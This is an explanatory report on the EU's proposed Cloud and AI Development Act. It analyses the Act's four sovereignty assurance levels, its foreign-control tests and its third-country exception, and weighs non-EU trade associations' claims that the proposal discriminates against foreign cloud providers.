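# Non-EU objections that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act discriminates against foreign cloud providers

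## The proposed Act, the European cloud market and who objects

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), an EU regulation, on 3 June 2026. It would speed up the building of data centres and grade cloud services by how well they protect European users from interference by foreign governments. Public bodies would have to buy services of a suitable grade. A provider under foreign control could reach the third of the four grades only by exception and could not reach the fourth. Three American companies hold most of the European cloud market. Trade associations that represent non-European technology firms have called the proposal discriminatory, which the Commission denies.

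### Cloud services and the companies that sell them

A company or ministry that uses the cloud rents computing over a network instead of buying the machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, uses the EU cybersecurity agency's division of cloud services into infrastructure, platforms and applications. A customer who rents infrastructure gets processing power, storage or networking. For example, the customer might rent a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and install an operating system on it. A platform, such as Microsoft Azure App Service, comes with tools for building and running the customer's own programs. An application is finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing service.

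AI depends on the cloud mainly because the hardware is expensive. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes high-performance computing, which a developer can rent from a cloud provider. Running the finished model takes less computing power. A small model will run on an ordinary computer, but a large one needs powerful servers. Many firms prefer to rent those too, because they can then adjust how much computing they use as demand changes. A firm that did not use the cloud would have to buy and maintain the equipment itself.

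The largest cloud providers are called hyperscalers. The glossary of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the staff study behind the proposal, gives Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud Platform as examples. They are much larger than their European rivals. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in a single quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud, a French provider, made capital investments of €361.4 million in its whole financial year. AWS and Azure each sell more than 200 different services, against about 80 at OVHcloud. The Commission's staff find that European firms cover basic infrastructure and platforms well but lag in ready-made AI platforms and integrated data analysis. They do not conclude that the European services are worse, but a customer who wants everything that one hyperscaler sells has to combine several European suppliers, which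 most customers would rather not do.

### How much of the market they hold

Three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the memorandum that opens the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

These figures all come from Synergy Research Group, an American market research firm. The impact assessment's endnotes lead to the firm, whose *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) contains the same 29% and 15%. It puts the three leaders' share at 70%, and the impact assessment gives "around 70%", so the proposal's "over" looks like a small embellishment.

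An independent check is harder to find. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended an act of this kind, put the three companies' share of the EU market at 65%. *Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2025), an earlier briefing for the Parliament, repeats that figure without the data behind it, so it is at best a weak confirmation. Synergy's estimates also vary between editions. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* reported an earlier edition, in which the three held 72% and the European share had dropped from 27% to 13%. It seems safe to say that the hyperscalers have roughly two thirds to three quarters of the market and European firms about a seventh, but arguments that need more precise figures are poorly supported.

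Synergy's figures cover infrastructure, platforms and private clouds that a provider hosts for a customer. They leave out applications, where some European firms do well. The German company SAP, for example, had almost half of the market for travel-expense software in 2023. But non-EU companies dominate office software, which a ministry is likely to care about more. Synergy also counts the United Kingdom as part of Europe. It is one of the region's two largest national markets, but the Act would not apply to its public bodies. European providers more than tripled their cloud revenue between 2017 and 2024, but their share fell because the market as a whole grew sixfold, to €61 billion.

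Europe is not unusual in relying on the same three firms. According to Synergy figures in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026), the three took 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. That total includes spending in China, where Chinese companies lead the market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that two companies entered Synergy's worldwide top ten for the first time in the following quarter, Anthropic and SpaceX, both American. For European public bodies, unlike American ones, all these suppliers are foreign.

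The Commission's staff attribute the American providers' lead first to US public contracts. The Central Intelligence Agency awarded AWS a $600 million contract in 2013, and intelligence and defence agencies later awarded much larger ones to AWS and its competitors. The staff say these contracts gave the providers a fixed income while the market was young. The providers then expanded into Europe before local firms had reached any size, and customers found it expensive to leave because of fees for moving data out, proprietary formats and long contracts. This account bears on the charge of discrimination because it suggests that a European government favouring European clouds would be doing roughly what Washington did in the 2010s. The staff come close to making that comparison but do not. One weakness in it is that the American agencies were buying from an industry that already led the world,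 which Europe's does not.

John Dinsdale, a chief analyst at Synergy, doubts that European providers can catch up through competition alone. American companies invest some €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he says presents "an impossible hill to climb" for a challenger. If he is right, rules about who may sell to governments are one of the few things that could threaten the hyperscalers in Europe. That would partly explain why the trade associations reacted on the day of the proposal.

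### What the Act contains, and where it stands

The proposal covers more than the provisions in dispute. A Cloud Leadership Initiative and an AI Leadership Initiative would support joint research with the member states. A separate title on data centres aims to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that each member state would have six months to designate at least one zone for faster construction, and that projects there would get a permit decision within twelve months. Title IV, headed "Autonomy", sets out the four grades, or Union assurance levels, and requires governments to decide which public activities need which level. It also contains the purchasing rules, including award criteria that credit bidders for strengthening the European cloud and AI industry. Across these parts, the Commission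 promotes open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and modify, as a way to reduce dependence on foreign products.

The complaint about discrimination is almost entirely about Title IV. Critics object to the upper two assurance levels; to Article 18, under which the Commission could open level 3 to providers from selected countries; and to Article 31, which could extend the requirements beyond the public sector. Even the sharpest critics of these provisions endorse the plan to triple data centre capacity.

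The Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* explains that it follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Both can amend the text, and it takes effect only if they agree on a common version. In November 2026 members of the Parliament were still working on it. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that they wanted the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry grow. Three days later, Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) reported that they wanted public bodies to buy more European cloud services, and noted that European suppliers remain small.

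### Who objects and who supports it

In a one-sentence summary of reactions on 18 November 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service wrote that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, "mostly non-EU", are concerned about access to the EU cloud market and consider the proposal discriminatory. The summary does not name any of them. The organisations' own public statements fit this description fairly well on the charge of discrimination, but less well on the debate as a whole, because a number of Europeans are unhappy with the Act for quite different reasons.

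The bluntest objection comes from CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade body. It is based in the EU but speaks for companies from outside it. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), published on the day of the proposal, the association argues that the Commission would exclude trustworthy providers because of where they are headquartered and how they organise themselves, regardless of how secure their services are. It adds that member states would have to identify uses that require levels which non-EU vendors "would be unable to meet by default", and that banks and energy companies might face the same constraints.

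The objection about unreachable levels is too broad. In Markeviciute's outline of the proposal, foreign-owned providers can qualify for levels 1 and 2, so the objection holds only for the upper half of the scale. CCIA Europe's position is also not entirely clear. Its statement calls on the Parliament and the Council to abandon the proposal, but in the same document the association's policy manager, Mitchell Rutledge, asks them to revisit the framework and replace rules about origin with verifiable technical security criteria. Rutledge's request implies that a government may reasonably test a cloud service for security before buying it, so the remaining disagreement is over whether it is fair to test ownership.

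Five days later CCIA Europe wrote to the EU's telecommunications ministers with the Tech Council of Australia, the Canada EU Trade and Investment Association and the Japan Association of New Economy. The letter, published by CCIA as *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026), is much milder in tone. The signatories, who say they represent companies from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and other partner economies, share the aim of strengthening European technology but object to "market access requirements" against companies with headquarters or owners outside the EU. They ask for a revision that respects non-discrimination, proportionality and openness to important trade partners. The letter shows that the worry extends beyond the American hyperscalers. Japanese and Canadian providers have a small share of the European market at most, but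 they would also count as foreign.

The hyperscalers made much the same case before there was a text. The Commission held a public consultation between April and July 2025, and Marcelin reports that Microsoft used it to warn against measures that discriminate against non-EU companies, arguing that they would breach the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. Hyperscaler representatives also argued for an open market in which providers would not need to have their headquarters in the EU.

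SAP is an exception to the pattern the research service described. It is one of the two largest European cloud providers, with about 2% of the market, and might expect to gain from rules that hold back American competitors. Yet it told the Commission in 2025 that new sovereignty rules were unnecessary because existing certified infrastructure was enough. It cited the EU's certification scheme for cloud services as an example, although the EU has still not adopted that scheme. By contrast, Dassault Systèmes, a French software company, suggested that a sovereign provider should have its headquarters in the EU.

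Eurosmart, an association of the European cybersecurity industry, supports the proposal itself. Its *Making CADA Deliver* (2026) welcomes the Act as an important step towards digital sovereignty and away from strategic dependencies. The German digital industry association Bitkom also supports the Act, with conditions. Its *Cloud & AI Development Act* calls for objective and verifiable criteria, for levels that reflect how sensitive each use is, and for openness to trusted partners "without diluting the framework". These requests are fairly similar to those of the Australian, Canadian and Japanese associations, which are alarmed by the Act.

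Other critics think the Act does too little. Nextcloud, a German software company, wants it to cover the private sector too. Some non-EU groups also oppose the hyperscalers. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, had urged the Commission to confront the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google directly. In *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, its Europe director, Max von Thun, compares the cloud to a power grid that Europe would never hand to three foreign corporations. Irion and Zuzanna Warso conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to shift public spending towards European technology. If they are right, foreign providers have less to fear than their associations suggest.

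The most awkward criticism for the Commission comes from European cloud companies. ICLE's *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 25 of their chief executives asked for rules on ownership and "effective control" like those of the European Defence Fund. Their trade association, CISPE, coordinated the appeal. By 1 July CISPE was warning that the Act would make Europe more dependent on American technology, because most independent European providers could not meet its sovereignty conditions. According to Lauwereys (2026), in *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, the Commission replied that sovereignty does not depend on the provider's nationality. That may answer CISPE, but it is harder to reconcile with levels 3 and 4, where control from a third country is normally enough to disqualify a provider, even if control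 and nationality are not quite the same thing.

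## How the four assurance levels treat providers under foreign control

The Act's criteria depend on who controls a cloud provider and don't mention its nationality. Control matters more with each assurance level. At level 1, a provider under foreign control has to meet one extra condition. At level 2, it has to show that neither its owner nor its owner's government can reach the service. Foreign control itself disqualifies a provider only at levels 3 and 4.

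Article 16 of the Commission's proposal creates the four levels. Their criteria are in Annex II of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Under Article 20, a provider that fails any requirement of a lower level cannot obtain a higher one. The criteria cover software but not hardware, so a European cloud could run entirely on American processors and still reach level 4.

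### What counts as control

The Act takes its definition of control from the regulation behind the European Defence Fund, an EU programme that finances joint military research. That regulation defines control as "the ability to exercise a decisive influence on a legal entity", whether "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediate legal entities". Some European cloud executives had wanted rules like the fund's, and the Act follows the fund on this point.

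An American parent company that never interferes with its Irish subsidiary still controls it, because control requires only the ability to interfere. Placing a Luxembourg holding company between the two would not change this, since indirect influence also counts. There is no set percentage of shares at which control begins. Annex III, an indicative list of the evidence that auditors should request, uses a 5% threshold only for disclosure. A provider has to name every owner with at least 5% of its capital or votes, and any owner with special rights, such as a veto over share transfers. The auditor then judges whether any of them has decisive influence.

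To judge who controls a provider, the auditor would look at who can appoint directors and who can push through or block strategic decisions, so a minority shareholder with a veto might count as controlling the company. Control can also arise without shares. Annex III mentions very important long-term supply agreements combined with structural links, and financial dependence so deep that a lender could extract concessions in strategic parts of the business.

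A provider can pass the level 3 test in Annex II without being European-owned. A French company mostly owned by American pension funds could qualify if no fund, and no group of funds acting together, had decisive influence. Some descriptions make the test sound stricter. The law firm Covington, for example, writes on its blog Inside Global Tech that level 3 requires a provider to be owned and controlled in the EU, though its summary otherwise agrees closely with the annex.

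The criteria also seem to leave out private individuals, since they refer to control by a third country (any country outside the EU) or by a legal entity established in one. Read literally, they would allow a European cloud company wholly and personally owned by an American billionaire to reach level 4, which the Commission is very unlikely to have intended.

### What each level requires

The conditions for level 1 are mostly geographic. A provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure and assets there, including those of subcontractors that help deliver the service. It must also keep customers' data in the EU, including metadata and telemetry (the records a service collects about its own use). A public body can waive the location requirements by explicitly asking for something else. The provider's staff may work anywhere, and the provider may outsource technical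 support to a company outside the EU, as long as the support remains traceable and secure and does not compromise the provider's autonomy. The provider must also disclose and supervise its subcontractors and follow state-of-the-art cybersecurity standards.

Level 1 has only one condition about foreign control, and it concerns software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break in. A provider under foreign control must guarantee, with support from independent sources, that its controller's home country has no law or practice that forces the provider to report vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The concern is that a government that learns of a flaw this early can use it for spying. China has imposed a reporting duty of this kind on makers of network products since 2021, so a Chinese-controlled provider would probably fail at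 level 1. The United States appears to have no comparable general duty.

Level 2 also requires everyone who helps run the service to work in the EU. Technical support must begin and end there, and subcontractors need an EU establishment. If a public body decides it needs staff who are security-screened EU citizens, the provider must have them available. The service needs a cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" grade. Until the EU has a certification scheme for cloud services, a national certificate or proof of compliance with the highest standards in EU law is enough. Data generated by the service may not be used to train any AI system that a foreign company operates.

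A provider under foreign control can reach level 2 if it proves that it has put legal, technical and organisational safeguards in place. They must achieve four things:

- the owner does not use its control to restrict the provider's ability to deliver the service;
- no third country, and no company established in one, can get at customer data;
- none of them can interrupt the service or degrade its quality;
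- the owner's control does not force the provider to apply foreign sanctions or embargoes, unless EU or national law treats them as legitimate.

These safeguards have to work even against the provider's own parent company, which is established in a third country. Annex III sets an even stricter standard, under which the auditor should see proof that the provider is unable "legally, technically and operationally" to comply with any request for customer data, even encrypted data. The provider should also tell the public body about every such request, confirm that it refused, and keep a record.

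A cloud provider can use software from outside the EU at level 2, but it must take precautions. It must give the auditor a software bill of materials, which is a complete list of the components in the service. It must also block any remote features that the manufacturer could use to tamper with the system, submit security-relevant components to source code audits, and have a plan for moving to other software if the supplier fails or a foreign government intervenes. The provider can meet these duties only if its suppliers cooperate. This may be one reason why Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes the consequences as immediate and material for American enterprise software companies as well as for the hyperscalers.

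At level 3, neither the provider nor its subcontractors may be under foreign control, whatever safeguards they have, unless the Commission has adopted a decision on the country concerned under Article 18. (Annex II cites Article 19, but that article is about self-assessment, so this looks like a numbering error.) A provider that benefits from such a decision must still prove the same four things as at level 2, and should give reasonable access to its code.

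Level 3 also requires staff to be EU citizens, with national security clearance if they handle classified information. Outside firms that provide support must be free of foreign control too. However, the subcontractor category is narrower than at level 2. It covers only firms that might need access to classified or sensitive information, so a company that only delivers software may fall outside it.

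Level 4 has no exception for any country. It requires a certificate at the "high" grade and extends the control test from the company to its code. The provider must demonstrate that no foreign government or company has effective control over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of its software. Effective control includes the ability to materially influence which security problems get fixed and whether a component has a long-term future. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the level is meant for the most sensitive uses. The firm also notes that the level 4 data rule covers sensitive data, which a public body could no longer allow to leave the EU. Because the levels are cumulative, the level 3 rule that all customer data must stay in the EU would still apply to other data.

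### How a provider obtains recognition

For level 1, the provider assesses its own service against the criteria, collects the evidence and publishes an EU statement of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the result. It then submits the statement and the evidence to a national authority. Small and medium-sized firms can skip this step, because every member state would have to recognise their statements automatically. A hyperscaler could not use this exemption through a small subsidiary, since the EU's definition of a small firm takes the rest of the group into account.

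For levels 2 to 4, the provider must hire and pay an independent auditing organisation. The auditor may not have sold the provider related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and its fee may not depend on the outcome. The auditor writes a report and gives a positive or negative opinion. A negative opinion comes with recommendations and a timeframe for fixing the problems. After a positive opinion, the provider can apply to the national authority, and must hand over all the evidence it gave the auditor.

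The authority has 60 days to assess the application. It can ask for more information, which normally pauses the 60-day period for no more than 30 days. It either rejects the application, after giving the provider 30 days to comment, or prepares a draft decision to recognise the service. It sends any draft decision to the authorities of the other member states, which have a further 60 days to submit a reasoned objection or ask for clarification. If none of them does, the authority adopts the decision and the service holds its assurance level throughout the EU.

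If another authority objects, the first can drop its draft or keep it. If it keeps the draft, the objecting authority may take the dispute to the Commission, which makes a binding decision. The Act sets no deadline for that decision. A provider under foreign control, such as an American company, may find a sympathetic authority in the country where it has its European base, but a single sceptical authority elsewhere could delay its recognition and bring in the Commission.

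After a provider is recognised, an auditor reviews the report each year and confirms, updates or revokes it. The provider must report any material change as soon as possible, which would surely include a takeover by a foreign investor. Other member states and the Commission can ask the responsible authority to investigate a provider, and the authority has two months to answer. A public register would list all recognised services and show revocations for five years, which gives providers a commercial reason to avoid losing recognition.

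The first recognitions are unlikely before late 2028, because Jones Day gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption and the Act would apply a year after it enters into force. The criteria might change by then. Parliament and Council can amend them now, and Article 16 would later allow the Commission to change Annexes II and III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or Council can block but not rewrite. The Commission would have to review both annexes at least every 18 months.

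### Whether a provider without a head office in the EU can apply

Under Article 17, providers apply to the authority of the country where they are established. Article 25 gives exclusive competence to the member state where the provider has its main establishment, meaning the head office or registered office from which it exercises its "principal financial functions and operational control".

A Canadian company that served European ministries directly from Toronto would have no such office, and so no authority to apply to. Even if it could apply, it would fail the first criterion of level 1, which is establishment in the EU. To qualify, it would have to set up a European company.

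The position of a hyperscaler's European subsidiary is less clear. The Act defines a provider as the legal entity that provides the service, so the relevant head office should be the subsidiary's, not the group's. If the subsidiary manages its finances and operations from Dublin, it can apply to the Irish authority. But if it has its registered office in Dublin while engineers and executives in Seattle make the operational decisions, it does not meet the wording of Article 25, and no member state is clearly competent. The Act has no fallback, such as the legal representative that several other EU digital laws require companies without an EU office to appoint.

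From level 2 upwards, Annex III makes it harder still for foreign-controlled providers to qualify. Auditors should check that the provider has its central administration and main establishment in the EU and does its banking and accounting only there. They should also check that its presence is genuine and stable, and that it is more than "a non-EU provider offering services in the Union".

The Commission almost certainly meant foreign-owned subsidiaries to be able to apply. Levels 1 and 2 contain conditions specifically for providers under foreign control, which would be pointless if no such provider had an authority to apply to. National authorities would most likely read Article 25 generously. Still, the wording gives any government that dislikes an application grounds to object, which clearer drafting would remove.

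### Where four different providers would stop

Four hypothetical companies that want to sell cloud services to a European ministry illustrate the effect of the criteria: the Irish subsidiary of an American hyperscaler; a German company with German owners that runs the same hyperscaler's software under licence; a French company with French owners that develops its own software; and the Dutch subsidiary of a Japanese provider.

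| Provider | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish subsidiary of a US hyperscaler | Can qualify | Only if it can shut out its parent and the US authorities: criterion (g) | Stops at (g), foreign control | Stops at (g) |
| German company with licensed US software | Can qualify | Can qualify with code audits and a migration plan: (i) | Can qualify if the licensor neither controls it nor supports the service | Stops at (i), control of the software |
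| French company with its own software | Can qualify | Can qualify | Can qualify with staff who are EU citizens: (d) | Can qualify, with some doubt about open-source components: (i) |
| Dutch subsidiary of a Japanese provider | Can qualify | Same test as the US subsidiary: (g) | Stops at (g) unless the Commission has recognised Japan | Stops at (g) |

The Irish subsidiary should have little trouble with level 1 if it already keeps its servers and its customers' data in Europe. At level 2 it has to cut the service off from its parent, which wrote the software. The parent's engineers could keep developing the software but could no longer log in to fix faults, and European auditors would have to inspect the security-relevant code. If the United States sanctioned a European judge, the subsidiary would have to keep providing that judge's email. The hardest requirement is that the subsidiary be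 legally unable to comply with a data request, because the CLOUD Act, a US law, reaches data held abroad. At level 3 the subsidiary fails however good its safeguards are. The only remedies are an Article 18 decision on the United States or a change of ownership.

If the hyperscaler gave up the subsidiary and licensed its technology to the new European owners, the subsidiary would resemble the German company, which can reach level 3 because Annex II permits foreign software at that level. The subsidiary would have to plan for the loss of its main supplier, identify alternatives and test them, although Annex III accepts a substitute with "minimal viable functionality" where no equivalent exists. It could not use the licensor's engineers for support, even through their European office, so it would need its own staff who understand the licensed code well enough to repair it.

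The larger risk for the German company is the control test. If its whole business depends on one long contract that the American hyperscaler could end, an auditor might decide that the hyperscaler has a decisive influence on it. Annex III suggests that a supply contract alone would not be enough, since it refers to such contracts "coupled with structural links", but that wording leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. A note in the same annex states that joint ventures between an EU company and a foreign one can qualify "for this level", which probably means level 3, because the note comes shortly after a condition for that level. A minority stake for the hyperscaler therefore need not disqualify the company.

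The German company cannot qualify for level 4, because the hyperscaler controls how the software develops. Only this level excludes American technology as well as American control. This helps to explain CISPE's warning that the Act would deepen Europe's dependence, since a ministry could satisfy level 3 with a service that is American except for its operator and owners.

The French company's ownership does not exclude it from any of the four levels, but Level 3 would bar it from using British or Indian engineers, or a support contractor with an American parent company, to work on the service. If the company has a subsidiary in the United States, it must prove that the subsidiary has no access to European customers' data and no authority over European staff.

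It is also unclear how level 4 treats open-source software. Cloud providers that write their own software usually build on open-source components, and American companies or foundations lead the development of many of these. Level 4 could be read as excluding such components, because it requires that no foreign entity has effective control over their evolution. It could also be read as allowing them, because a separate criterion for open-source software requires only protection against remote tampering. Annex III points towards the second reading. It calls for a provider to warn its customer if an open-source component comes under the control of a foreign company or foundation, which would make little sense if such control meant automatic exclusion. Under the stricter reading, hardly any provider, European or not, could reach level 4.

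The Dutch subsidiary faces the same criteria as the Irish one, whatever the differences between Japanese and American law. At level 2, those differences would help the Dutch subsidiary prove that nobody can compel it to hand over data. They could also persuade the Commission to make an exception at level 3, but they are irrelevant at level 4.

### The charge of exclusion and the Commission's reply

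No criterion refers to the headquarters of a corporate group, so CCIA Europe's charge that companies are shut out for their headquarters and structure is not quite accurate about headquarters. Annex III calls for the address of the global headquarters, but as evidence about control. The distinction makes little practical difference to a hyperscaler, whose headquarters and controlling company are both American. It would matter more to a company that has managers in California but is legally established in Europe and has no dominant shareholder.

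CCIA Europe also calls levels 3 and 4 "closed-market requirements dressed up as policy thresholds". That description fits level 4 better, because at level 3 a hyperscaler can still earn licence fees, though it gives up control of the service and presumably some of the profit.

Testing the charge of discrimination requires separating the criteria that single out foreign governments or companies from those that apply to every provider. The first group consists of the guarantee about vulnerabilities, the four proofs at level 2, the exclusion at levels 3 and 4, the ban on foreign-controlled support firms and the software control test at level 4. The criteria on establishment, the location of data and staff, citizenship, certification and the software bill of materials are neutral in form and apply to Swedish and American providers in the same way.

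The neutral criteria can still be harder for a foreign firm to meet. A global company may cover nights by handing work to staff on another continent, and at level 2 it would have to build a separate European operation. This is presumably why CCIA Europe complains that providers would have to reorganise their global operations. But companies can solve such problems with money, and the hyperscalers have the most to spend. A source code audit or a round-the-clock team of EU citizens may be a heavier burden for a small European provider. The charge of discrimination is therefore weak for these criteria.

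The discrimination objection is much stronger for the control criterion. If a German company and an American company each own a service that runs the same software in the same data centre, with the same staff and safeguards, the German service can reach level 3 but the American one cannot, whatever technical changes its engineers make.

The same asymmetry applies to subsidiaries. A European parent with an American subsidiary can reach even level 4 by separating the two legally, technically and organisationally, but an American parent with a European subsidiary can use separation only up to level 2. A reasonable but incomplete defence is that a parent can give orders to its subsidiary but not the reverse. A foreign government can still put pressure on a European parent through its business abroad. The annex also does not address whether the law of an EU member state would allow its own authorities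 to demand data or interrupt a service.

The Commission describes the framework in its proposal as a "transparent, non-discriminatory blueprint for digital autonomy" and says it is compatible with the EU's international commitments. It promises companies from partner countries access to the internal market if they meet the required levels. The Commission also defends the framework as proportionate, arguing in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that most public services would not need the highest levels and that member states would assess case by case where levels 3 and 4 are necessary.

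"Transparent" seems fair. The criteria are public and an independent auditor applies them, which is better than letting each ministry define a sovereign cloud for itself. The claim of proportionality depends mostly on how many public bodies would require the upper levels. "Non-discriminatory" is the hardest to accept. The Commission can argue that the two services in the example are not alike, because one of them has an owner that must obey a foreign government. The Article 18 exception supports this argument, since it makes the home country's law decisive at level 3. Level 4 is inconsistent with it, because a provider from a country whose laws posed no risk would still fail.

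The Commission's stated aims also go beyond security. One of the four specific objectives in the proposal's financial statement is for European providers to hold a larger share of the European market by 2035. Protection of public order is a separate objective. The market-share objective makes it harder to present market exclusion as an unintended side effect, but it does not prove that the control criterion is protectionist, since a government can want both security and a larger share for its own providers.

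Irion and Warso criticise the design from the opposite direction. They argue that the Commission frames dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but addresses it with the methods of information security regulation. That seems a fair description of Annex II, which mostly resembles a security standard, with documents to produce and safeguards to test, though the control criterion is the main exception.

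CCIA Europe wants purely technical criteria, which would remove that exception. Level 2 already works in roughly this way for providers under foreign control, so the association is in effect asking to extend the level 2 approach to more sensitive uses. The title of its October 2026 position paper, *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work*, suggests that it now hopes to amend the Act and no longer expects it to be withdrawn.

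In recital 48, the Commission responds to the technical approach by arguing that the special "sovereign" services providers have launched for European customers don't solve the main problems, which are the reach of foreign laws and the possibility of disruption. This is a serious argument, but it creates a difficulty for level 2. If no safeguards can protect a service from the laws that bind its owner, an American subsidiary cannot honestly prove what level 2 demands, and the framework excludes the hyperscalers from level 2 as well as the top two levels. If good safeguards can protect the service, it is less clear why they should not count at level 3. The proposal leaves auditors and national authorities to settle this when the first American subsidiary applies for level 2, and the Commission decides if they disagree.

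## How a non-EU country could qualify its providers for level 3

Foreign control normally keeps a cloud provider out of level 3, but Article 18 of the Commission's proposal creates an exception. The Commission could list a country as an "associated third country", and auditors could then assess that country's providers against the level 3 criteria. The Commission would base the listing on the country's laws and trade policy, so a company could not obtain the exception through its own actions. The exception does not apply at level 4.

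### How the Commission would decide

The Commission would list a country through an implementing act, which a committee of officials from the member states votes on. A qualified majority against the draft would normally block it. The European Parliament would have no veto. Even a country that met every condition would have no right to be listed, because Article 18 provides only that the Commission "may" adopt a decision. The article sets no deadline or application procedure.

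The Commission has less discretion over removing a country. It must repeal, amend or suspend the decision if information shows that a listed country no longer meets the conditions. Article 18 has no notice period and does not settle what happens to a ministry that already relies on a provider from that country. The closest rule allows up to 12 months to move to another service, but it applies to moves required by a new risk assessment. A ministry choosing a supplier for ten years would therefore have a reason to prefer a French provider to a Japanese one, even if both held level 3.

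Providers from a listed country would still be at a disadvantage to European ones in other ways. They would have to prove that their owners and governments cannot reach the service, and they would also face a restriction on who can provide technical support. Under the European Commission's Annex II, the exception relaxes the control test for a provider and its subcontractors. It does not seem to apply to a separate level 3 criterion, which excludes outside support firms under foreign control and has no exception for listed countries. If the Commission listed Japan, the Dutch subsidiary of a Japanese company could seek level 3, but other European companies in the same group probably could not provide its technical support. The subsidiary's own staff would have to be EU citizens, so it could not bring Japanese engineers to Amsterdam to work on the service. The support rule may be an oversight,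 since it undoes part of what Article 18 offers.

### The six conditions

A country must meet all of these conditions at once:

- it has a relevant adequacy decision, which is a Commission finding that personal data is about as well protected there as in the EU;
- it has no power over the provider that conflicts with the EU Data Act's rules on foreign governments' access to non-personal data;
- it has no measures to make the provider degrade or interrupt its service, or apply sanctions, unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law;
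- it has no measures that impede the supply of the provider's state-of-the-art technologies and services;
- it keeps its market open to EU cloud services;
- it gives EU-controlled cloud services equivalent access to its public contracts.

A country can meet the Data Act condition without giving up its power to obtain data from abroad. The Act lets a provider give a foreign authority non-personal data held in the EU if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without an agreement, the foreign legal system must require the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate. It must also let the provider object before a court that can take account of interests that EU law protects.

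The conditions on disruption and technology, if read literally, are so broad that the list would stay empty. Any country whose courts can order a provider to shut down an illegal service has a measure that can interrupt service. Any country with export controls impedes the supply of some advanced technology. The Commission would presumably count only measures that could harm European customers, but neither condition contains that limit. Recital 61 doesn't add one, because it refers to safeguards ensuring "no risk" of unauthorised access or possible disruption.

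### The United States

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that the US CLOUD Act makes it difficult for American companies to reach level 3 and that parts of US law would be incompatible with the criteria, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. This was a political remark about a draft, and the Commission cannot make a formal assessment until the Cloud and AI Development Act becomes law. Until then, any verdict on an individual condition is an interpretation of the text.

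The United States has a partial adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023. It covers only companies that certify to the US Department of Commerce that they follow the framework's principles. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have certified. Recital 61 directs the Commission to establish whether an adequacy decision covers a whole country or only certain sectors or certified organisations, and whether it extends to the data processing involved in the service. It doesn't specify what should follow if the coverage is partial. Article 18 requires only a "relevant" decision, so the United States could plausibly pass, at least for the hyperscalers.

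That route would not be very secure, because the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU-US Data Privacy Framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. The EU's General Court upheld the current framework in September 2025, but the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

The United States would probably fail under the Data Act's rules. An ordinary American search warrant might satisfy them, because a judge issues it for specific data and the provider can contest it. Foreign-intelligence surveillance is much less likely to satisfy them, because the court that oversees it has approved the rules of whole programmes and not each target. The Commission accepted the American limits on surveillance when it adopted the Data Privacy Framework, so it would have to explain why they are good enough for personal data but not for other data. The proposal's explanatory memorandum argues that the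 framework deals with data transfers, while sovereignty also includes operational autonomy. That argument addresses the risk of disruption well, but it does little to explain why the standard for access to data should differ.

The United States fails Article 18 most clearly on sanctions, even if the article is read generously. It applies its sanctions on Cuba and Iran to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and an EU regulation forbids companies in the EU to comply with many of those sanctions. US law can therefore require an American company's Irish subsidiary to do something that EU law prohibits.

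The technology condition looked like a smaller problem until 12 June 2026, nine days after the proposal. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that the US Department of Commerce that day barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable AI models. Anthropic could not identify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. The company called the order a misunderstanding that it expected to resolve. Article 18 refers to technology that a cloud provider supplies, so an order to an AI developer would count only where a cloud provider resells the model, as the hyperscalers do with many models. The condition concerns measures a country has in place, and even a brief suspension shows that the US government has the power to cut off access.

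The United States should easily meet the market-access condition, because its commercial market is open to European cloud companies. OVHcloud, for example, runs data centres there.

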